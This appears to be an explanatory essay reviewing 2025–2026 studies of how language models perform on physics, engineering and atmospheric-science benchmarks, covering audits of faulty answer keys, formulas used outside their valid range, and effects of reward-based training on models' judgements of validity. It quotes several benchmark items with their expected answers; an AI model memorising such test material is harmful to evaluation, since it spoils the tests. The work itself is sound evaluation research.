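By 2026, models' low scores on several physics benchmarks no longer matched physicists' experience of using the models. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked experts to find out why for six benchmarks, ranging from undergraduate exercises to research-style problems.

Physics PhD students reviewed 250 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in four of the six benchmarks and judged what caused each failure. They attributed 143 failures to the question or its answer key, 95 to the grading program and 12 to the model. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Specialists reviewed 106 questions from the other two benchmarks, CMT-Benchmark (on the theory of solids and liquids) and CritPt (on research-level physics), whether or not the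 model had failed them. They found 51 defective questions and repaired 48.

The researchers then tested the models again on the questions that were left, with a more flexible grader. These are the average scores of GPT-5.6-Sol:

| Benchmark | Questions, before → after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
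| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The gains have different causes. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the graders had rejected correct answers from the model. On Humanity's Last Exam, the model got about 96 questions right before the audit and about 91 afterwards, so its score rose only because the audit removed 86 questions, all of which the model had failed. Removing them is legitimate if they were defective, but that depends on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers labelled the same question from that exam, they disagreed in 24 of 84 cases, and a third review settled the disagreements. In the first four benchmarks, the reviewers also never checked answers that the graders had accepted, so a wrong answer that matched a wrong answer key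 would still have counted as correct.

Several of the bad answer keys depended on an unstated assumption. In one UGPhysics question, a spring pulls a particle back towards equilibrium against a resistive force. The question asks whether the particle can ever return faster when the damping is below its critical value. The key's answer is no, following the familiar rule that critical damping is fastest. But that rule holds only if the particle must not overshoot, a condition the question doesn't state. Released from rest, a critically damped particle approaches equilibrium without ever reaching it, while a less damped one passes through it. GPT-5.6-Sol correctly answered yes but was marked wrong.

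A CMT-Benchmark question about a model of magnetism did not specify the number of dimensions, but its answer key was true only for a one-dimensional chain. A CritPt question did not specify which of two common definitions of spin to use, and the choice changes the energy by a factor of four. The missing information there is a convention rather than an approximation, but the effect on the score is the same. A PRISM-Physics question asked for an electron's time of flight without giving any distance or timing data. The model replied that the time could not be determined from the information given, but the answer key gave 33 nanoseconds, so the model was penalised for correctly rejecting the question.

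The kind of error that remained after the corrections is more worrying than the number of errors. Ansari and colleagues examined 45 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol still failed at least three times out of four, and one recurring error was applying a valid result where it does not hold. In a problem about a projectile that explodes in flight, all four attempts used the centre of mass to relate the places where the fragments land. The centre of mass follows the original path only while every fragment is in the air. Once one lands, the ground pushes on it, so the argument needs an extra assumption about when the fragments land.

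Another pattern was to reach a conclusion that held for only part of the range the question allowed. In one case, all four attempts accepted that a material was superconducting and overlooked an allowed limit in which its electrons cannot move between sites. Checking that limit would have exposed the mistake. The audit doesn't count how often each pattern occurred, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from failing to check conditions.

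### Fifty unpublished calculations

Corrected benchmarks still contain questions that a model may have seen in training. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, avoided this by asking physicists for 50 problems with unpublished answers. Each would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running as an agent with code and web search, got 49 right at an average cost of about $2.30. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got 46, and the other three agents scored between 21 and 34. Each agent had only one run, so small differences in score mean little.

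Astra at first appeared to have missed several more problems, but when the experts rechecked them, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions, which suggests that the best model is now useful for checking the answer key on this kind of work.

Many of the questions name the approximation to use. In one about small heavy particles drifting around a pair of vortices, the author specifies the unsteady Stokes regime, in which viscosity dominates the flow around each particle, and gives the equation of motion to use and a correction to leave out. In another, about microbes that feed on each other's waste, the author tells the solver to use the cavity approximation, a standard method for large random systems. Solving these problems takes a lot of skill, but the solver doesn't have to decide whether the method fits.

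One problem is to find the spacing of the first disturbances close to a flat plate in a flow of air or water, given a Reynolds number (speed times length, divided by the fluid's kinematic viscosity) of 160,000. The expected solution treats the fluid as incompressible, but the problem doesn't state this assumption. In air, a plate 1 metre long reaches this Reynolds number at about 2.4 m/s, where constant density is an excellent assumption. A plate 1 centimetre long reaches it at about 240 m/s, roughly 70% of the speed of sound, where the assumption is poor. A specialist would assume the slow case by convention, and the models presumably did too, but we can't tell from their final numbers whether any of them considered compressibility.

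The clearest test of whether agents check a formula's range of validity was largely unintended. One problem concerns a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime, but the closest published paper covers five dimensions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used the paper's formulas without adapting them to four dimensions. Astra and Opus solved the problem, so the strongest agents can recognise that a published formula needs adapting, at least when the question states the number of dimensions.

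Without web search, Astra failed three more problems, two of which it wrongly declared impossible to solve.

### Tasks that leave the modelling to the solver

Engineering contests instead give teams a loosely described situation, and the teams have to decide what to include, what to ignore and how to defend those choices. *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 43 such tasks as the highest of its three levels. Level 1 problems need one formula, for example to calculate the energy that a 200-watt drone uses in half an hour. Level 2 problems need several steps but have a single right answer, for example whether a given battery can power a 6 km flight that is half uphill. A Level 3 task might be to design a delivery drone and justify the design.

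For Levels 1 and 2, Zhou and colleagues also wrote other versions of each problem, to find out where models go wrong. The averages for 16 models were:

| Version of the problem | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9% | 66.6% |
| Reworded, often with new numbers | 81.5% | 61.6% |
| With formulas, constants and any assumptions supplied | 85.5% | 68.6% |
| Reduced to pure mathematics | 89.4% | 79.2% |

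Removing the engineering context raised the Level 2 score by almost 13 points. In one example, the original problem says that a platform 2 m wide sinks 0.01 m under a load of 60 kg, and asks for its length, given the density of water. The mathematical version asks for 60 / (2 × 0.01 × 1000). Whoever wrote that version had already decided that the platform floats level, has straight sides and displaces water equal in mass to the load, so the solver only has to do the arithmetic.

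Poor assumptions probably don't explain the whole 13-point difference, because the rewriting also removes the need to read the description, recall the formula and convert units. Supplying formulas and assumptions while keeping the context added only 2 points to the original score, so most of the difficulty seems to lie in turning a description into an equation. Choosing a simplification is part of that step, but the experiment cannot measure its effect separately.

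Level 3 problems have no single right answer. Two language models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each response out of 10 against detailed marking criteria, and human reviewers adjusted the scores. The criteria cover four abilities: extracting the relevant information, reasoning with engineering knowledge, trading off conflicting goals and handling uncertainty. Recognising valid approximations is part of reasoning with engineering knowledge. The tested models were weaker at this kind of reasoning and at handling uncertainty than at the other two abilities.

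The human experts averaged 8.7, and the best model, GPT-4.1, averaged 7.1. The human score for the original tasks comes from prize-winning contest entries, graded on criteria adapted from the contests' criteria, so it reflects top human performance on a test designed for people. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may well have closed.

Some of the marking directly rewards the choice of a simplification. In one task, eight people pull on ropes to tilt a drum and bounce a ball on it, and the solver has to find the drum's tilt after a tenth of a second. One response got 2.5 points out of 4 for simplifying the physics. According to the published commentary, ignoring damping was reasonable over such a short time, but the response should not have assumed that every rope pulls at the same angle.

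The commentary also lists as justified the response's treatment of the drum as a uniform cylinder with a moment of inertia of ½mr², where m is its mass and r its radius. That formula is for a solid cylinder spinning about its own axis, but this drum tilts about a horizontal axis. For a flat solid disc, the right value is half as large. Open-ended tasks give the solver a real choice, but judging that choice can be as hard as making it.

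### How much a near-perfect score shows

On an optimistic but reasonable reading, the result of 49 out of 50 shows that current models can carry out difficult approximations across more fields than any single physicist covers, including many small decisions about which terms matter. For a well-specified calculation, Astra is probably a better choice than a typical physicist. Inability to do the mathematics no longer explains bad approximations by the best models.

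It also seems right to read these scores more sceptically, as weak evidence of what a model does when nobody names the method or the limit. This gap in the evidence doesn't show that models choose badly. Chandra and colleagues make a similar point about their own results. They note that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after someone has picked a question and turned it into something solvable. If the problem proves too hard, a good researcher finds a simpler one that is still worth solving. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, current agents are not good at this, but they have no measurements of it and say that other researchers may have found otherwise.

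Changing the conditions of a known problem gets somewhat closer to the missing evidence. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 63 problems that require deriving a published result and 43 that require working out what follows when the theory's conditions change. Scores ranged from 49% to 68% on the published results and from 19% to 74% on the changed conditions, so models that are fairly similar at reproducing known physics can differ widely at adapting it. Tools helped four of the models complete more of the changed problems, but conceptual errors remained.

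Even there, the author tells the model that something has changed. A harder test would pose problems where the standard formula fails, without warning the model, as researchers have begun to do in atmospheric science.

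## Formulas used outside their range in atmospheric science

Many simple formulas in atmospheric science hold only for certain gases, particle sizes or temperature ranges. *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models* (Ran, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether language models notice when such a formula no longer applies. Most of the models tested often used the formula anyway, sometimes after judging it invalid. Two frontier models in thinking mode did far better, though on a different and probably easier set of problems.

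### One problem in four versions

The test covers 72 mechanisms, each consisting of a standard formula, the limit beyond which it fails, and the formula that should replace it there. Ran and colleagues picked them from textbooks and research papers. One author checked all three parts against the source, and a second repeated the check independently. The mechanisms come from ten branches of atmospheric science and from neighbouring fields such as hydrology. Because the authors chose them by hand and favoured fairly uncommon formulas, the error rates below apply to these 72 and not to atmospheric calculations in general.

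For each mechanism, a program writes problems in four versions:

- an inside version, where the standard formula holds;
- an outside version, which moves one quantity past the limit so that the formula fails;
- a version with the formula given, which is the outside version plus a sentence stating the correct formula;
- a warning-only version, which is the outside version plus a sentence saying that the standard treatment does not hold, without naming a replacement.

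Ran and colleagues accepted a mechanism only if the standard and correct answers agreed within 2% on the inside problems and differed by at least 15% on the outside ones. All four versions also had to include every quantity the replacement formula needs, because an unfamiliar extra number in the outside version could have revealed the change.

The model answers by writing a short program, which the testers run. An answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the answer key. The standard formula is off by at most 2% on problems inside its range and by at least 15% on problems outside it, so using it gives a correct answer only inside that range. No problem has an error between 2% and 15%, where a sensible scientist might accept either formula.

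As with the pair of acid problems, full marks on both versions don't show that a model considered the limit, because it may have used the replacement every time. The result is informative when a model answers correctly inside the formula's range but incorrectly outside it.

### Doubling carbon dioxide

Extra carbon dioxide makes it harder for heat to leave the Earth. Climate scientists measure this as radiative forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance in watts per square metre. A table in the IPCC's *Working Group I* report (the IPCC is the UN's climate science panel) gives a simple formula for it:

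F = 5.35 · ln(C/C₀),

where C₀ is the starting concentration and C is the new one. For small changes the logarithm is almost a straight line, so

F ≈ 5.35 · (C − C₀)/C₀.

Starting from a carbon dioxide (CO₂) concentration of 280 parts per million (ppm), the linear formula adds about 0.019 W/m² of radiative forcing for each extra ppm. In this mechanism, the linear formula is the standard one and the logarithmic formula is its replacement. For a doubling to 560 ppm, the linear formula gives 5.35 W/m² and the logarithmic formula gives 3.71 W/m².

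| CO₂ (ppm) | Linear (W/m²) | Logarithmic (W/m²) | Linear too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290 | 0.191 | 0.188 | 1.8% |
| 308 | 0.535 | 0.510 | 4.9% |
| 420 | 2.68 | 2.17 | 23% |
| 560 | 5.35 | 3.71 | 44% |

The acceptance rule allows inside problems up to about 291 ppm and outside problems from about 368 ppm upward.

The logarithm comes from the way carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light. In *Analytical Models of Instantaneous Radiative Forcing across Opacity Regimes*, Czarnecki, Polvani and Pincus (2025) explain that the gas absorbs most strongly at the centre of a band of wavelengths and exponentially less on both sides. The centre is already opaque, so adding more gas mainly widens the range of opaque wavelengths. If absorption at a distance d from the centre is proportional to e^(−d/l), where l sets how fast it falls off, then doubling the gas moves each edge of that range outward by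 l · ln 2, however much gas there was before. Each doubling therefore adds about the same forcing.

A linear formula is correct for some other gases, such as the refrigerant CFC-12. CFC-12 is so scarce that the air remains nearly transparent throughout its absorption band, so doubling the amount of gas doubles the absorption. Methane falls between the two cases, and its usual formula contains a square root. A solver therefore has to know which gas is present and roughly how much.

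Climate scientists normally use a logarithmic formula for carbon dioxide forcing, so calling the linear formula standard is a little odd. Because the logarithmic formula is well known, a wrong answer is harder to blame on obscurity. The problem does encourage a linear estimate, however, by treating the forcing as a rate per ppm.

The logarithm is also an approximation. The IPCC cites agreement within 5% between its simplified formulas and detailed calculations. Etminan (2016) found that at 2,000 ppm, carbon dioxide forcing is about 10% higher than the IPCC's value. If an outside problem used a concentration that high, the more accurate answer would be marked wrong under an answer key based on the logarithm.

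### Gas in a cloud, fast winds and cold snow

The chemical mechanism starts from Henry's law, c = Hp, where c is the concentration of a gas dissolved in water, p is the pressure of the gas above the water, and H measures the gas's solubility. The standard calculation for a cloud uses the gas's initial pressure as p, so it assumes that the drops take up too little gas to change the pressure.

That is usually safe, because clouds contain very little water. Schwartz (1987), in *Both Sides Now*, puts the liquid at between 0.1 and 1 millionth of a cloud's volume. A very soluble gas can nevertheless dissolve in large enough amounts to drain the air around the drops. Suppose a closed parcel of air starts with the gas at pressure p₀ and contains L litres of water per litre of air. With R for the gas constant and T for temperature, each litre starts with p₀/(RT) moles of the gas. Afterwards p/(RT)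 moles remain in the air and HpL moles are in the water, so

p₀/(RT) = p/(RT) + HpL, which gives c = Hp₀ / (1 + HRTL).

The standard formula overestimates the concentration by a fraction HRTL. In a cloud at 25 °C with L at one millionth, the error is below 2% when H is below about 800 moles per litre per atmosphere. For hydrogen peroxide, H is about 80,000, so the formula gives about three times the correct concentration.

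In one of Ran and colleagues' outside problems, the standard formula gives 41,600 nanomoles per litre, but the correct answer is 19,400. Those two numbers imply that HRTL is about 1.14. HRTL is also the ratio of the dissolved gas predicted by the standard formula to the total gas the parcel started with, so the standard answer dissolves about 14% more gas than existed. A solver could catch the mistake by comparing these two amounts, as with the weak-acid shortcut in very dilute solutions.

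Other mechanisms produce errors that appear suddenly rather than building up gradually. A Doppler radar measures how fast rain moves toward or away from it, but can only represent speeds up to a limit. It displays speeds below the limit correctly, but speeds just above it wrap round to the other end of the scale. In one problem, rain moving at 21.0 m/s appears as −7.88 m/s, so it seems to be moving the opposite way. A solver who checks only whether the answer looks plausible has no reason to doubt it.

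The standard snowmelt formula divides the heat supplied by the heat needed to melt a given amount of snow. It overestimates melt when the snowpack is below 0 °C, because some of the heat must first warm the snow to that temperature. In the example, the formula predicts 38.9 mm of melt, but the correct figure is 28.2 mm.

### Accuracy on either side of the limit

Ran and colleagues tested nine models from five families, all with weights that anyone can download. They ran seven of them with thinking mode both on and off. All 16 configurations did worse on the outside problems than on the matching inside problems. The drop ranged from 12.8 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 23.5) for Gemma 4 31B with thinking on to 57.1 points (45.6 to 68.5) for the much smaller Gemma 4 E4B with thinking off. These figures cover 69 of the mechanisms, because the researchers later reworded the other three.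 Including those three makes every drop larger.

This range comes from open models with at most 31 billion parameters, although the paper's abstract attributes it to frontier models. The larger models that Ran and colleagues tested had thinking mode off. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, dropped by 27.6 points (15.5 to 40.3). On nearly the same mechanisms, GPT-5.5 dropped by 12 points, GPT-5.4 by 20 and MiniMax-M3 by 32. GPT-5.5 still solved 87% of the outside problems.

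Across the 16 open configurations, between 32% and 69% of the wrong answers to questions outside the standard formula's range were within 2% of the value that formula gives. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the share was 46%. Random errors would rarely land that close, so in these cases the models very probably used the formula where it doesn't hold. The other wrong answers could come from choosing the wrong replacement for the formula, bad arithmetic or misreading the question.

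Thinking mode did not consistently shrink the drop in the open models, and it increased Qwen3-8B's drop from 31 to 53 points. The drop can grow even when a model improves, if it improves more on the easier half of the test. This happened with Qwen3-8B on a related set of 38 textbook problems. With thinking on, its score rose from 27% to 54% on the originals and from 9% to 29% on versions where the usual method fails, so the drop grew from 18 to 25 points.

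Models might also do worse on any problem that departs from the textbook version, even if the usual method still works. Ran and colleagues tested this with problems from AtmosCoder-Bench, a benchmark that an overlapping team had introduced a few months earlier in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026). That team had collected 436 textbook problems and then made "traps" by changing one condition of a problem so that its usual method gives a wrong answer. Ran and colleagues compared traps that move a problem outside its formula's range with altered problems in which only a geometric detail changes and the usual method still works. On 54 traps that they had not used before, accuracy fell 12.7 points more (interval 4.4 to 21.3) than on the problems with a changed detail. In an earlier comparison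 with 38 traps, the extra fall was 11.1 points, with an interval that just included zero. So moving a problem outside its formula's range seems to lower accuracy in itself, though this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the 72 mechanisms.

They also calculated the original method's error on a larger collection of traps. The median error was 55% for the 280 traps where the error is clearly defined. This median doesn't represent errors in ordinary scientific work, because they built the traps so that the two answers would differ.

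The mechanism accounted for 44% of the variation in outside accuracy, and the branch of science made no detectable difference. For seven mechanisms, every open configuration that could solve the inside version failed the outside version at least half the time. One is the square-root formula for methane. Another concerns a sun photometer, which measures haze from the brightness of the sun. The standard formula treats the atmosphere as a flat layer, but the real atmosphere curves with the Earth, so the formula underestimates the haze by 21% when the sun is 3 degrees above the horizon.

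### Judging a formula invalid and using it anyway

The warning-only version raised accuracy by 0.7 to 8.4 points over the plain outside version. Stating the correct formula raised it much more, to between 8 points below and 14 points above the inside score, depending on the configuration. Some configurations beat their inside scores, probably because they no longer had to recall any formula.

In one experiment, Ran and colleagues also asked DeepSeek V4 Flash, with thinking mode off, to state with each solution whether the standard formula held. It said no for 32% of the problems outside the formula's range and 6% of those inside it, a difference of 26.5 points (16.5 to 37.4). In a test with equal numbers of both, its "no" answers would be right about 84% of the time and its "yes" answers only about 58%, so a "no" is useful evidence and a "yes" is much weaker evidence.

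But the judgement had little visible connection with the calculation. When DeepSeek V4 Flash got an outside problem wrong after calling the formula valid, its answer matched the standard formula 52% of the time. When it got one wrong after calling the formula invalid, the share was 53%. In the second case, the model said that the formula didn't apply and then reported the number the formula gives. The dilute-acid equivalent is a reply that finds the acid 42% ionised, notes that this breaks the 5% rule and still reports pH 4.37.

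This comparison covers only wrong answers. If the judgement sometimes led the model to the correct formula, those replies would count as correct and be excluded from both groups. The 52% and 53% therefore show that the model often uses the formula despite a "no", but not that a "no" never helps.

A separate experiment tested more directly whether the model's judgement of a formula can help it solve the problem. The model first judged whether the standard formula was valid, without solving the problem. If it judged the formula invalid, the researchers compared two prompts for a solution. One reminded the model of its judgement and told it to solve the problem accordingly, and the other only asked it to solve the problem.

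| Model, thinking off | Outside problems judged invalid | Change in accuracy on those problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.1% | −6.0 points (−26.9 to 14.7) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13.4% | +2.5 points (−1.9 to 8.4) |

The reminder changed each model's accuracy by less than one point over all 425 outside problems. This is largely because the models rarely judged the formula invalid, so few problems could benefit. The interval for Qwen3.5-9B is too wide to rule out a useful or harmful effect. A large benefit looks unlikely for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

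DeepSeek V4 Flash rejected the standard formula on 13% of problems outside its range when the question came first, and on 32% when the question came with the solution. The wording and the timing of the question may both have contributed to the difference. A tester who reports how often a model recognises a formula's limits should also report the prompt, because the same model can give very different rates with different prompts.

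### Frontier models in thinking mode

The frontier models did much better with thinking on. Ran and colleagues tested two of them in this mode on 46 traps from AtmosCoder-Bench and on the original textbook problems behind them. Both models scored between 97% and 99% on the traps.

| Model | Thinking mode | Traps solved | Original problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | off | 78.3% | 79.0% |
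| GPT-5.5 | on | 98.6% | 92.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | off | 56.5% | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | on | 97.1% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | off | 67.4% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | on | 73.9% | 79.7% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 56.5% to 97.1% without being given a hint or a formula. This result deserves as much weight as the drops on the 72 mechanisms, and arguably more for anyone deciding whether to trust a current frontier model, because stronger models have since come out. Ran, Ma and colleagues found much the same on the first 67 traps, which include misleading directions and definitions as well as formulas outside their range. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved about 96% with thinking on. The paper nevertheless concludes that even frontier models remain weak when a problem's conditions rule out the familiar method, which seems too strong a claim for models in thinking mode.

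The traps may inflate frontier models' scores. Ran, Ma and colleagues admitted a trap only if a carefully reasoning frontier model could recover the answer, to screen out unfair questions. GPT-5.5 also proposed 62 of the first 67 traps. The researchers acknowledge that these choices favour the strongest models. If the 46 later traps went through the same filter, a score near 100% partly results from this selection.

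The traps also seem easier than the 72 mechanisms. GPT-5.5 with thinking off did about as well on the traps as on the original problems, but lost 12 points on the mechanisms. Gemma 4 31B with thinking on solved 94% of the 38 traps it attempted, but lost 13 points on the mechanisms. Ran and colleagues report no thinking-mode results on the mechanisms for GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek V4 Flash. These two frontier models might also lose some accuracy there with thinking on, but probably not much, given how much thinking helped them on the traps.

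A problem about two balls shows how reasoning can fail. Each ball is 4 cm wide, and their centres are 8 cm apart on a frictionless surface at 43° north. The balls are pushed straight at each other with equal speed, and the Earth's rotation deflects each one slightly to its right. The solver must find the speed at which they just miss each other.

The usual method assumes that the deflection is small and that the balls pass at the midpoint. With S for the distance between centres, v for the speed and f for a constant that depends on latitude, each ball reaches the midpoint after a time S/(2v). By then it has moved sideways by fS²/(8v). The two sideways movements together must equal one diameter, d, so

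v = fS² / (4d).

But balls this close together come nearest to each other before they reach the midpoint. The exact answer is

v = f(S² − d²) / (4d).

When S is ten times d, the usual method gives a result only 1% too high. Here S is twice d, and the method gives 3.98 micrometres per second instead of 2.98, which is 33% too high.

Ran, Ma and colleagues tested nine configurations on this problem, three times each. Only five of the 27 runs were correct, and 18 returned the usual method's answer. Seven of the nine configurations made this mistake at least once, including at least three in thinking mode, since only four had it off. The same configurations could solve the original problem. In the transcripts, the models stated the assumption that the centres reach the midpoint but did not check it.

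Results with thinking off still matter in practice because thinking makes a model noticeably more expensive to run. Someone who needs thousands of routine calculations has a reason to turn it off, and those are the calculations people are least likely to read.

### Recognising the limit or recalling the replacement

A model can fail an outside problem because it doesn't identify that the standard formula no longer applies, or because it does but can't produce the right one. The four versions help to separate these causes. A warning that the problem is past the limit barely helped the open models on its own, while adding the correct formula removed most of the loss. Ran and colleagues conclude that access to the right formula is an important constraint, which seems right for small models and models with thinking off.

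It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. In another experiment, DeepSeek V4 Flash, with thinking off, attempted outside problems from 17 mechanisms. It solved 23% without help, 54% with a handbook of 60 formulas that included the right one, and 97% with only the right formula. With the handbook, the model doesn't have to remember the formula, but it still has to realise that it needs a different one and pick it out. Apparently this was at least as hard as remembering the formula, although the handbook's length may also have been distracting.

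Asking models to recall relevant formulas before solving improved accuracy on problems outside a formula's range by 11.3 points (4.9 to 18.4) for Qwen3.5-9B, but by only 1.4 points (−5.2 to 8.1) for Qwen3-8B. So at least some of the time, Qwen3.5-9B could produce the right formula but needed prompting to use it.

Missing knowledge is a less plausible explanation for the failures on the carbon dioxide problem. Three small models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral 3 8B, made 64 attempts at each of 20 outside problems with thinking off, and none of the 3,840 attempts was correct. It would be surprising if none of the models had learned that carbon dioxide forcing is logarithmic, one of the best-known facts in climate science. More likely, a question framed as a rate per ppm led them to multiply. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show whether a model lacks a formula or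 fails to retrieve it. They also trained small models on these problems, which raised accuracy without making the models better at judging when a formula applies.

The thinking-mode results suggest that frontier models' larger problem is retrieving the right knowledge, not lacking it. DeepSeek V4 Flash couldn't have gone from 56.5% to 97.1% on the traps if it had lacked the knowledge to solve them. But some of the 72 mechanisms use rarer formulas, which a frontier model may not know. Running GPT-5.5 or a newer model in thinking mode on all four versions would help settle this. If the model still failed the plain outside problems but solved them with a warning, it would be failing to notice the formula's limit. If it also needed to be given the replacement formula, the warning alone would not have been enough for it to produce one.

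Until someone runs that test, the safest way to use a small model, or a large one with thinking off, is to put the correct formula in the question, though this only helps people who already know which formula applies.

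## What training on correct answers does to judgements of validity

Instead of supplying the formula with each question, researchers can train the model to work without it. Ran and colleagues tried this on small open models by rewarding correct final answers. The models solved many more problems but got worse at judging whether a formula applied. Rewarding that judgement separately taught the models to make it, even for mechanisms they had not trained on.

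### Why a problem that is never solved teaches nothing

The method was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks each answer the model produces, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that passed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, describes it as checking the final answer but not the steps that led to it. This is convenient when a right answer is easy to recognise but a good solution is hard to demonstrate. It also means that the model gets the same reward for a right answer whether or not it checked that the shortcut it used was valid.

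In the experiments by Ran and colleagues, the model wrote eight programs for each problem. A program earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the key and 0 otherwise. Training compared each reward with the average of the eight, and made the above-average programs more likely and the others less likely. If all eight programs failed or all eight succeeded, every reward equaled the average and there was nothing to reinforce.

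Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. The chance that a group of eight contains both a success and a failure is

1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸,

where the subtracted terms are the chances that all eight fail and that all eight succeed. For p = 0.1 this is 57%, and for p = 0.001 it is 0.8%. A model that succeeds one time in ten can therefore learn from more than half of its groups, while one that succeeds one time in a thousand learns nothing from 99 groups in 100. Groups without a single success are common. In a training run on hard problems in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), they made up 42–51% of the total.

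### What the models learned

Ran and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B on 190 textbook problems and numerical variants of them. Its accuracy rose by 19 to 24 points on problems it had not trained on, including some from soil science and ecology. Random rewards changed the scores by less than 4 points, so the gain came from rewarding correct answers.

They then trained on 70 of the mechanisms themselves, split into two groups. They trained on one group and tested on the other, then swapped them. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on 46 textbook traps from 2.2% to 16.8% (95% interval 9.2 to 25.0), and Qwen3.5-9B's from 34.8% to 54.9% (43.5 to 66.3). Qwen3.5-9B's score after training roughly equals that of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model about 30 times larger, with thinking off. But DeepSeek V4 Flash scores far higher with thinking on and needs no extra training, so thinking mode is the better option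 for most users.

Whether the model learned a mechanism depended heavily on what it could already do. In the table, a mechanism counts as learned if the trained model solved at least half of the outside problems for that mechanism. The table leaves out mechanisms whose problems the model could already solve half the time before training.

| Correct attempts before training | Learned by Qwen3-8B | Learned by Qwen3.5-9B |
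|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5% | 6 of 32 | 4 of 9 |
| 0.5% to 2% | 10 of 14 | 2 of 3 |
| 2% to 10% | 7 of 9 | 2 of 4 |
| Over 10% | 10 of 10 | 16 of 16 |

For 14 mechanisms, Qwen3-8B had failed all 1,280 attempts before training. Thirteen of them, including methane's square-root formula and the exponential growth of saturation vapour pressure with temperature, stayed unlearned in every run that used rewards alone. When Ran and colleagues continued one run on eight unlearned mechanisms, seven still earned no reward in roughly 8,500 further attempts each.

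A model with no successes in a sample may still be able to succeed, though. A model with a true success rate of one in a thousand would fail all 1,280 attempts more than a quarter of the time. Qwen3.5-9B started with no successes on five mechanisms and learned two of them, the logarithmic formula for carbon dioxide and the sun photometer near the horizon.

### Supplying the formula during training

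If the obstacle is that the model never writes the right program, training it on a few copies should help. Ran and colleagues tested this on 17 mechanisms that Qwen3-8B had rarely solved and had not learned from rewards. In each of two runs, they randomly assigned each mechanism 0, 1, 2 or 4 worked examples and trained the model on them before the reward training began. Qwen3-8B had written these example programs when told the correct formula, so it could use the formulas but rarely produced them without being told.

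The model learned the mechanism in 16 of 26 cases with examples and in none of 8 without them. Final accuracy was 61 points higher with examples (38.5 to 82.9). Most of the gain came from the reward training that followed. One example raised accuracy to only 3.3%, and reward training then raised it to 55%. This small initial gain can be enough because, by the group formula, about 24% of groups contain both a success and a failure at p = 0.033.

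A repeat with another small model, Ministral 3 8B, gave a difference of 50 points, but the interval was wide, from −20 to 94. Only three mechanisms had no examples in that experiment, and the model learned one of them anyway. When training stated the formula in a sentence instead of showing a program that uses it, Qwen3-8B's accuracy changed by 6.5 points, but the interval (−9 to 20) includes zero.

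The other approach was distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's output. The teacher was a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B with the correct formula in its prompt. The student saw only the problem. At each step of the program the student wrote, training moved its probabilities for the next piece of text toward the teacher's. Accuracy on seven mechanisms that the student had never solved rose from 0% to 71% (40 to 95). It stayed at 0% when the teacher had no formula or had the formula for a different mechanism.

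Neither method clearly helped beyond the mechanisms it covered. The distilled models solved fewer than 10% of the textbook traps, a smaller share than the models trained on rewards alone did.

### Better answers and worse judgements

To measure judgement, Ran and colleagues again asked the model to state, with each solution, whether the standard formula was valid. The score is the share of outside problems on which the model calls the formula invalid, minus the same share for inside problems.

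Suppose a model labels the formula invalid for 12 of 20 outside problems and 2 of 20 inside problems. It scores 60% − 10% = 50 points. A model that always answers "invalid" is right on every outside problem but scores 100% − 100% = 0, the same as a model that never answers "invalid".

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score after answer rewards, on the mechanisms learned | −9.5 (−19.5 to −0.3) | −15.2 (−27.3 to −4.2) |
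| Score with judgement reward minus score with answer reward only, on new mechanisms | +25.3 (15.8 to 35.6) | +54.9 (44.3 to 65.4) |

The first row covers mechanisms on which the models had become much more accurate. Their judgements of validity on those mechanisms got worse, though the interval for Qwen3-8B barely excludes zero. The second row covers training in which a fifth of the reward depended on judging validity correctly, and the benefit extended to mechanisms outside the training set.

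The second row compares two trained models, so part of the difference may be harm done by the answer reward. The models trained only on answers also never had to state a judgement during training, so they may have been out of practice. The judgement reward may also reduce accuracy. Ran and colleagues set a test in advance that required accuracy to stay within 3 points of the answer-only version. Neither model met that condition in the main analysis, though Qwen3.5-9B did once they added a second run. It seems that small models can learn to judge validity if they are rewarded for it, but the effect on accuracy is unclear.

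A likely reason for the decline is that a model can answer correctly without judging validity, because the replacement formula is right on both sides of the limit. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned one general formula instead of a choice between two. This is harmless and perhaps even preferable for the calculation itself, but it is a problem when a user asks whether a quick estimate is good enough, or when the model has no general formula for a mechanism.

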